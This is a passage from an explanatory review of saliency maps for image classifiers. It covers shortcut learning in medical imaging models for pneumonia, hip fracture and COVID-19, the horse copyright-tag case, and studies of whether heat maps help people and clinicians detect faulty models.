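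With the square at 95%, the combined VisFIS objective raised accuracy, made the model rely more on the garment and moved the maps strongly towards it, but faithfulness fell. The researchers interpret this to mean that the map had changed more than the model. Before the correction, the map was implausible but quite faithful, because it highlighted the square and the model was using the square. Afterwards, the model was still somewhat sensitive to the square, but the map no longer showed this.

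The 1.6-point gain in accuracy is, if anything, optimistic, because the researchers reported each objective at the penalty weight that gave the highest accuracy on the shortcut-free test. This selection did not favour plausibility, yet plausibility rose much more than accuracy.

### Goodhart's law and its limits here

The researchers explain this pattern with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A developer wants a model that uses the right evidence, and agreement between the map and the mask is a proxy for that. In a model trained without regard to its maps, the proxy may carry some information. Once the loss rewards agreement, training makes whatever change most easily reduces the penalty, which need not be a change in the evidence the model uses. Because a map can change without a matching change in the model's behaviour,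 a developer who has trained a model on its maps cannot use those maps to confirm that the training worked. Testing the model on the foreground-only and shortcut-only images is a better check because it measures the predictions.

The exact form of a penalty affects how easily it can fall without having the intended effect. Both attribution penalties in this experiment work on normalised maps, in which the scores are shares of a total. Suppose the gradients inside and outside the garment each add up to 1, so half the attribution lies outside. If training raises the inside total to 9, the outside share drops to 10%, although the output is as sensitive to the square as before. The penalty of Ross and colleagues uses the gradients themselves, so it would not fall in this case. This may be one reason that penalty restored accuracy on digits with grey squares, while the normalised versions achieved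 so little against a coloured square.

The penalty weights may also have been too low. They went no higher than 1, and the invariance penalty was sometimes a hundredth of the prediction loss, whereas Ross and colleagues advise making the two about equal. The researchers reply that the maps had already stopped improving at small weights, but larger weights might still have affected the predictions further. The researchers do not reject attribution penalties altogether, and cite work on detecting cracks in metal in which the target map came from the physics of the material. To test the Goodhart explanation more directly, they suggest training models towards deliberately implausible maps to see how far the maps can change while the models' behaviour stays the same.

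## Medical imaging models that failed at new hospitals

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the shortcut or arranged the data so that the model would fail. When a model fails in practice, nobody knows the cause in advance. A saliency map can then draw attention to a cause that nobody suspected, or show where in the image an already suspected cause lies. Both are useful, but only the first use supports the hope that developers can use maps to catch faults before a model goes into use.

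### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They also tested it on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

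| Training data | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The rest of the bottom row suggests a cause, because the same model scored far below 0.931 when tested within either hospital alone. The pooled test also compares sick patients from one hospital with healthy patients from the other, and 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai were labeled "pneumonia", compared with only 1.2% at NIH.

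About 91% of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. If we pair each pneumonia case with each of the other X-rays, a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would be right in 73% of pairs (0.91 × 0.80) and tie in another 25%. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for the actual test set.

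So the model was not necessarily worse at reading X-rays in Indiana. Its AUC there was about the same as within Mount Sinai and higher than within NIH, but it no longer had the advantage of recognising the hospital. The Indiana AUC is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and NIH. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899, while the Indiana AUC was 0.641. The rise on pooled data is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict the disease. The evidence that they also became worse in Indiana is weaker, because the confidence intervals for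 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

The saliency maps in this study explain a different network, which the researchers trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its maps were bright at the corners of the image, and in individual X-rays they highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. This shows that the token could reveal the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model used it.

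The same maps divide the X-ray into 49 cells, and on average 36 of these were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. A cell in a network this deep also responds to its surroundings, so the count may exaggerate how widely the evidence is spread. Even so, using a mask to penalise the network for relying on anything outside the lungs would probably leave it other ways to recognise the hospital.

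Zech and colleagues found another shortcut at Mount Sinai. A network could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only after going through the images by hand.

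### Hip fractures and the scanner

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found the cause of a model's success without testing it at a new hospital or using a saliency map. They used 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. An image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Models using the same image features could also identify the type of scanner (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). A model given no image, only facts about the hospital's procedures such as the scanner and the department, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

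The image model might therefore have been detecting the circumstances in which the X-ray was taken instead of the fracture. To find out, Badgeley and colleagues tested the same model on altered test sets. For each of the 207 test X-rays with a fracture, they selected one without a fracture, matching more of these circumstances in each successive set.

| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
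|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than chance. Matching on age and sex alone, a more common precaution, would not have revealed the problem. A saliency map might not have revealed it either, because a scanner's effect, like the colour cast in earlier tests, isn't confined to one part of the image.

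The result is weaker evidence about well-trained networks. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs, without further training on X-rays, and summarised its output for each image in ten numbers. These numbers captured the largest differences between images, chiefly those between scanners, so a small detail such as a fracture line was unlikely to be captured. They also retested a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, which first crops the image to the hip joint and keeps it at a higher resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 on both random and matched test sets, although fewer variables were available for matching.

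A model that relies on the circumstances surrounding an image can mislead doctors even at the hospital where it was trained. If its score partly reflects a recent fall, a doctor who already knows about the fall will count the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient's data as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both.

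### COVID-19 and the edge of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so a detector could label the X-rays correctly from any difference between the sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector. Their first dataset combined 112,120 X-rays from NIH with 408 collected by volunteers from online sources and figures in scientific papers. The second came from hospitals in a single region of Spain, but its positive and negative X-rays again came from separate collections.

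DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 when tested on the same dataset, but 0.76 on the second, Spanish dataset. Networks trained on the Spanish data had an AUC of 0.995 on that data and 0.70 on the first dataset. When tested on the other dataset, the first networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5), and the Spanish-trained networks lost more than half.

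A drop like this does not show what caused it. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model's performance fell from 0.76 to 0.67 between two sets of patients at the same institution. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations before they turned to saliency maps. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also remained when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so patients whose X-rays looked normal could not alone explain the drop. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* also reports that the researchers saw the drop first and then set out to pinpoint the shortcuts.

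The saliency maps came from expected gradients, with COVID-negative training images as references. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows from published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the shoulders.

DeGrave and colleagues justify their choice by saying that such methods provably give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. That is true for pixels the network ignores in every image, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that the scores can fail to reveal how the output responds to small changes in a particular image. The main evidence that the network relied on the markers therefore comes from a further experiment, in which DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays.

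Researchers swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to about one half. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the output more. The probability for the positive X-ray fell only to about 99%, so the marker was not the network's only evidence.

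The maps highlighted the shoulders only in COVID-positive images, where they tended to reach the upper border. In negative images, the shoulders usually sat slightly lower. DeGrave and colleagues guessed that the network was using shoulders in the top corners as a sign of COVID-19. When they moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the border, the estimated probability of COVID-19 increased from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

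The researchers also trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. In this kind of system, one network alters images while another tries to tell them from real ones. The alterations changed the lungs, but also added or removed markers and changed the borders of the images. The COVID-19 detectors usually classified the altered images as the new class. This method can reveal differences that a heat map cannot show, such as a change in brightness, but it finds what separates the two collections of X-rays, which may not be what the detector uses.

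Some of these shortcuts were visible without any model. The markers and the differences at the borders showed up when DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the X-rays in each collection. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* searches the data with networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Like the scanner's effect, these differences have no specific location that a saliency map could highlight.

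### The horse classifier

The clearest success for saliency maps involves photographs of horses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories that researchers had already used for years. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear model to a summary of small patches of texture in the image. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the right images first. On horses, the two classifiers scored almost the same, at 82% and 80%, so the scores did not suggest a fault.

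They used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where R is a unit's score and zᵢⱼ is how much unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit with a score of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The pixel scores therefore add up to the output.

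The neural network's map of a horse photograph highlighted the horse. In the Fisher vector classifier's map, almost all of the score was in the bottom-left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. The average map over many horse photographs was bright in the same corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presents spectral relevance analysis, a way to find such cases without inspecting every map. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions.) The method computes a map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and groups similar ones. To group them, it links maps that resemble each other into a network and looks for parts of the network with few links between them.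 The eigenvalues, a list of numbers calculated from the links, indicate how many such parts there are, and a large jump in the list suggests clearly separate groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

The procedure returned four groups for the horse photographs. Maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and maps in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions. Maps in the remaining two groups highlighted the tag, one group for upright photographs and the other for wide ones.

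Editing the photographs confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. It no longer recognised the horse in the example shown when the tag was removed, and it predicted a horse when the tag was added to a picture of a sports car on a meadow. The neural network's output hardly changed when the tag was removed.

The 2015 paper had already reported the tag, so clustering recovered a known fault there, but it also found a new one with aeroplanes. The neural network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips of sky, and one group of maps highlighted these strips. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected maps by hand for all 20 categories. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly. Nobody had suspected the strips, and no drop in accuracy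 had prompted the search.

*Feature salience* (2026) gives a reason to keep the editing step. It tested the same method with the horse study's settings and, as described earlier, found that the maps highlighted watermarks whether or not the network had learned to use them. The researchers also extracted the pattern that accounts for most of the variation across all the maps of watermarked images. The watermark was clearly visible in this pattern, even for networks that had never seen one in training. A group of maps with a bright tag may therefore show only that some photographs have a tag. The maps in the horse study did distinguish the classifier that used the tag from the one that did not, but that study's researchers had used a different version of the method for each classifier.

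### Maps against radiologists' outlines

In a larger test, Saporta and colleagues (2022) checked whether maps mark the disease itself. They compared seven attribution methods, across several network designs, with radiologists' outlines of abnormalities on chest X-rays, and had other radiologists draw outlines as a human benchmark. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Grad-CAM did better than the other methods, but that the maps from all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or complicated in shape, and came closer when the network was more confident. Its coarse grid may explain part of the weakness on small abnormalities, because it can't trace a small spot even if the network relies on that spot alone.

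A map may score poorly in this benchmark because it is wrong about the network, or because it correctly shows that the network uses regions outside the outlines. A map of DeGrave and colleagues' detector that highlighted only the left-right marker would miss every outline of diseased lung, yet it would identify something the detector did use. Agreement with the outlines measures plausibility, and adding more methods or radiologists to the comparison would not make it measure faithfulness. Telling the two explanations apart requires altering the X-ray and checking how the network's output changes.

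Tests that do this can rank the methods differently. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the highest-scoring parts of chest X-rays and measured how well the network's prediction held up. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

| Which parts of the X-ray remained visible | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.735 |
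| Integrated gradients | 0.711 |
| Random selection | 0.683 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| Score-CAM | 0.491 |

Grad-CAM, the method that came closest to the radiologists in the other benchmark, did worse here than a random selection. The researchers had preferred the Grad-CAM maps by eye, and they concluded that the measure should be used with caution. They may be right, since Song and colleagues found that scattered gaps do less damage than large ones. But preferring maps by eye is a judgement of plausibility, so it cannot settle whether Grad-CAM or the measure is at fault.

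Newer, more general benchmarks have the same problem. *Saliency-Bench*, one of the collections Chen and colleagues used in 2026 to test their attribution penalty, describes the goal as both highlighting what influences the prediction and aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning. These goals conflict when a model has learned a shortcut that a person would not use.

The AUC figures for pneumonia, hip fracture and COVID-19 come from network designs that were standard between 2018 and 2020, so they do not show how accurate medical models are in 2026. The causes of the failures are less specific to that period. In the COVID-19 study, changing the network made little difference, and Janizek told Physics World that changing the data and collecting better data had a far larger effect. A newer network trained on the same two collections could learn the same shortcuts.

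### Discovery or illustration

In all three medical cases, evidence other than a saliency map first revealed the failure. Zech and colleagues saw performance drop in Indiana, and their maps illustrated how a network could recognise a hospital. Badgeley and colleagues used no maps. DeGrave and colleagues began with a drop in performance and a well-founded suspicion about their data sources, and they cite the earlier pneumonia study for the markers. Maps came closest to making a discovery with the shoulders, where they suggested a specific hypothesis that the researchers then tested. The maps narrowed the search for the cause of a known failure.

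The copyright tag and the blue strips were real discoveries, but three conditions made them easier to find, and a difference between scanners meets none of them. Each cue occupied a fixed part of the image, a person could see at a glance that it was irrelevant, and it appeared in only some images of the class. The third condition helps clustering separate the maps into groups. If every horse photograph had carried the same tag in the same place, the maps might have formed a single group.

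Developers can also check the data for faults before training a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that checks large collections of X-rays and picks out a subset for people to review. A suspected marker is easy to remove. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* reports blanking out a 48-pixel border on its external test images to do this. Blanking the border would not have hidden which scanner took the hip X-rays.

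Saliency maps are most useful when a shortcut also works at the new hospital. In DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish data, 58% of the X-rays in the positive collection were taken from the front, as is common for patients too ill to stand, compared with 5% in the negative collection. Networks can detect this direction, and the patient's sex, in X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both datasets. An external AUC of 0.76 may therefore still partly reflect shortcuts.

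DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. This goes further than their experiments, which show that shortcuts could contribute to the external AUC but not how much. Their more general warning, that a model can pass a test at a new hospital for the wrong reasons, is well supported. With no drop in accuracy to prompt an investigation, a bright shoulder on a saliency map could be the first clue. To confirm that the model relies on the shoulder, a developer would still have to move it in the image and check whether the prediction changes.

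## Studies of people using the maps

A saliency map helps people only if they notice what it highlights and make better decisions as a result. To measure this, researchers give people a task and compare those who see maps with those who do not. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether participants did well because of the maps or because the images and predictions were enough. As a stricter control, researchers give some participants a heat map unrelated to the model, since any coloured overlay might make people look more carefully.

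### Spotting a faulty model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) classify faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model's parameters, or the images the model receives after training. The researchers tested four faults with up to 17 attribution methods.

| Fault | How they produced it | Did the maps reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the training data | Every bird on a sky background, every dog in a bamboo forest | Yes, they highlighted the background |
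| Wrong training labels | 10% of bird and dog labels flipped | No, a mislabelled image had nearly the same map as when its label was right (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Reset weights | Layers of a trained network randomised from the top down | Only with some methods; guided backpropagation and its relatives ignored the upper layers |
| Unfamiliar images | Pictures of clothing given to networks trained on digits, animals or everyday photographs | Not by eye; gradient maps resembled those of a network trained on clothing, although the pixel rankings were unrelated |

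The network with the shortcut certainly used the background, because it was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them. The evidence that the maps revealed this is weaker. Adebayo and colleagues did not check whether a network without the shortcut would give similar maps for the same images, and the later tests with hospital tags found false alarms of that kind. Their highest similarity scores, 0.78 to 0.98, came from comparing each map with the network's own map of the empty background. An edge detector would probably also score well, since the background has the same edges with or without a dog in front of it.

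They then asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience of machine learning. Participants saw four dogs at a time, with the predicted breeds and one kind of map, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether the model was ready for sale. The five conditions were a normal model and one for each kind of fault, and participants saw maps in all of them.

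Participants firmly rejected the models with reset weights or random training labels, as well as the normal model when it had to name dog breeds it had never seen. They mostly cited the models' wrong predictions as their reason, and the paper concludes that people rely primarily on predictions rather than maps. That was sensible here, because anyone who knows what a pug looks like could see that the model was wrong. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) adds that ordinary accuracy figures are enough to detect a fault such as reset weights, so a developer would not need a map to find it.

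The shortcut is the more important case. Each breed had its own background, such as a waterfall for Saint Bernards, in both the training and test photographs, so wrong predictions were unlikely to reveal the fault. The table shows the mean ratings.

| Map | Normal model | Model with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

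With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, people rated the faulty model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower, and most said that the map did not highlight what they expected. These maps probably did help, which the paper's summary understates. If the odd backgrounds alone had lowered the ratings, ratings should also have fallen among people who saw integrated gradients with equally odd backgrounds, and they did not. Some participants still recommended the faulty model, and SmoothGrad had a smaller effect in the 200-person study of unknown cues.

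Every photograph in the shortcut condition displayed the fault, and Idahl and colleagues argue that this makes the maps seem more useful than they are. They built a more realistic case from film reviews by deleting every negative training review that contained the word "movie". The resulting classifier did no better than chance on test reviews with that word, but fewer than 3.3% of reviews contained it. A developer who inspected 20 maps at random would have at most an even chance of seeing a relevant one. They would still have to notice that the highlighted word was a problem.

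### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output on new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used this idea in the largest of these experiments, with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Maps accompanied only the images they studied, so a map could not simply give away the answer. The score for an attribution method is

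utility = accuracy of people who studied its maps ÷ accuracy of people who studied no maps.

Each of the three tasks had about 30 people for each kind of map. The husky task came from Ribeiro and colleagues, who had trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. In the leaf task, the classifier separated two plant families that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape. The fox task used kit foxes and red foxes, two similar species that a standard network often confuses. For the huskies and foxes, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so participants could not succeed just by naming the animal. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds, in per cent.

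| Map studied | Husky or wolf | Leaf family | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Heat map unrelated to the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

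For the huskies, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, a utility of 1.34. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also improved accuracy significantly. For the leaves, the significant improvements were 8 to 10 points, from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The unrelated heat map helped little or not at all, so the benefit came from what the maps showed about the classifier. This is the best evidence that people can learn something true about a model from saliency maps.

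No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that location alone, which had been enough for snow and grass, was not enough for this task. If the map highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. As evidence, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that methods were less useful where the regions were more alike. But with only three tasks, the effect of this similarity can't be separated from whatever else made the foxes difficult.

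The most useful map also depended on what people had to find out. Grad-CAM was clearly best at exposing a whole background. Plain gradients helped little with that but were among the best for leaves, where the evidence may lie in fine veins and edges. A single ranking of methods would hide this difference, so developers need evidence about the kind of question they want to answer. Deletion test scores did not provide that evidence, and if anything, the methods that did better on deletion were slightly less useful to people.

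*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller experiment on a less obvious fault. In it, 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, they could study 12 similar photographs along with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw maps of those examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method from the horse-tag study. Those who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045). The difference is about half a standard deviation, but amounts to less than one extra correct prediction out of 14.

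Both groups did badly in absolute terms. The network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs, so a participant who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Errors were especially hard to predict. Participants across both groups were right about 79% of the photographs in which the network correctly reported the animal, 47% of those in which it reported an animal that was not there, and 37% of those in which it missed one. Missed animals are difficult to explain with a saliency map, because the map often shows hardly any evidence and cannot show what evidence was missing.

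The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. In the group with maps, 84% of the features listed were things a map can highlight, such as legs or outlines, compared with 55% in the group without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background and colour. If the network had relied on contrast or lighting, the maps could have drawn attention away from the real cause.

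### Deciding whether to accept a prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested a decision closer to everyday use, whether to accept or reject a label from a classifier. Their 320 online participants all saw the image, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. Depending on the group, they also saw one of the following:

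- nothing else
- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small areas that best support the prediction
- a heat map from software that finds the most noticeable object and ignores the classifier
- the three most similar training images with the predicted label

For ordinary ImageNet photographs, Nguyen and colleagues estimated how accurate the decisions would be if easy and hard images appeared in the same proportions as in the full collection. A rule that accepts any label with confidence above a fixed threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and the best group with heat maps reached 88.8%. However, people shown the heat map that ignored the classifier also beat the automatic rule by at least 6 percentage points. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from drawing attention to the main object rather than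 from information about how the classifier worked.

On dog breeds, the maps did not improve people's accuracy, and one kind reduced it. The test mixed ordinary photographs with adversarial ones, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the classifier fail. People who saw only the classifier's confidence were right 61.7% of the time. Grad-CAM users scored 60.6%, not significantly different, but users of extremal perturbation scored 56.7%, a significant drop of almost half a standard deviation. Showing people similar training images also reduced accuracy, to 57.2%, although this had been the most helpful addition on ImageNet.

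Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heat maps often mark a large part of the dog's body without identifying the feature that distinguishes its breed, which is similar to the problem with the foxes. They also found that people who saw explanations accepted the classifier's labels more often, except in the group whose heat map did not depend on the classifier. Accepting more labels helps when the classifier is right, but it mislabeled every adversarial photograph.

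How closely a map matched the human-drawn box around the object also poorly predicted whether the map helped people. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between this overlap (IoU) and the accuracy of people's decisions was 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were close to zero. Many people decided correctly with maps that barely overlapped the object, perhaps because they could recognise the object themselves.

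### Useful maps and good scores

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME by what people could do with them, how much people trusted them and how they scored on seven mathematical measures. The analysis covers 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom used one of the three methods. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three images of one ImageNet class with their maps. They then estimated the network's accuracy on that class and judged which of six more images it would classify correctly.

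| Outcome | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best score on how many of the seven measures | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than either of the other groups, and judged single images significantly better than LIME users. Guided backpropagation scored best on the mathematical metrics, including deletion and the share of the map inside the object's bounding box. The groups did not differ in trust or satisfaction, so asking people which maps they liked would not have identified the most useful method.

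However, the differences are small, and no group worked without maps. Although guided backpropagation had failed the early randomisation tests, its users scored within about two points of Grad-CAM users on both tasks. Participants may have got much of their information from the images themselves, in which case even Grad-CAM may have added little.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether a better score on each measure went with better estimates of accuracy. It did in some cases, including deletion for guided backpropagation and LIME. In others, such as insertion for LIME, better scores went with worse estimates. But each analysis compared only 12 classes, so a measure could appear to matter because its scores happened to be better for classes whose accuracy was easy to guess. The results show that none of these scores can yet replace a test with people.

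### Making a diagnosis

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians when a model is wrong, in a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers randomly assigned half of the 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see a heat map with each AI prediction and the other half to see the prediction alone.

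Each clinician read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be the cause. The news site McKnight's Senior Living reports that two of the nine cases came without AI, to measure each clinician's unaided accuracy. Unaided accuracy averaged 73%, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary from a US government patient-safety site. Some of the other cases came with predictions from a standard model, and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The table shows the change from unaided accuracy in percentage points, based on figures in the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

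| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | about −9 |

Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy from 73% to about 62%. Heat maps recovered only 2.3 percentage points of that loss, which was not a statistically significant improvement. One of the biased models relied on patients being over 80, and the University of Michigan says its heat maps highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density. The clinicians treat this kind of patient, so they should have noticed that the maps were implausible.

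A clinician who sees highlighted bone has to realise that bone density indicates age, that the model uses age as evidence of disease, and that its prediction therefore deserves less weight. Clinicians trained to read such maps might do better, but the result is strong evidence against relying on heat maps alone as a safeguard.

Research on clinicians has grown quickly since then. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies found in a search up to November 2025, 23 of them published in 2025. Most tested saliency maps, though the review also covers other kinds of explanation. The median study had only ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

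Of the 34 studies that directly measured diagnosis or other decisions, 23 found an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. But a study that compares clinicians working alone with clinicians who have both a prediction and an explanation cannot show which of the two helped.

One of the stronger studies in the review separated the effect of the maps from that of the AI predictions. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with AI predictions, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with maps added. The gain from adding maps was not statistically significant, and some of it may reflect practice because the conditions came in a fixed order. The review nevertheless lists the overall rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive effects of explanations.

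In the review's only study of AI during live clinical work, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients, and this had no effect on their diagnoses. In another of the stronger studies, more detailed explanations made AI advice on breast cancer harder for 28 clinicians to understand and lowered their diagnostic accuracy.

Clinicians generally liked the explanations, and 24 of 33 studies found that trust or confidence rose. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made people less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found an improvement, both with designs intended to make clinicians question the AI. In one of the two with negative results, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases even when researchers had deliberately chosen cases it got wrong. Higher trust therefore doesn't show that explanations make AI safer to use.

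### Would trained developers do better?

Most of these participants had little time to learn. Colin and colleagues' experiment took five to eight minutes, and about half of Kares and colleagues' participants had never used a saliency map. A developer may spend weeks with one model and learn what its maps normally look like. Some methods may take practice to use. In Colin and colleagues' husky task, people who studied plain gradients were about 2 points less accurate than the group without maps in the first round, but 10 points more accurate in the third. People who studied Grad-CAM maps were about 20 points more accurate than the group without maps from the first round.

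The few results from experts do not show a large benefit. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, compared with 73% for untrained Grad-CAM users in the main study. Five people are too few to show that experts do worse, and knowing how Grad-CAM works may not help people recognise what is in an image. The 54 quality testers, most of whom knew some machine learning, did seem to benefit from two of the three kinds of map.

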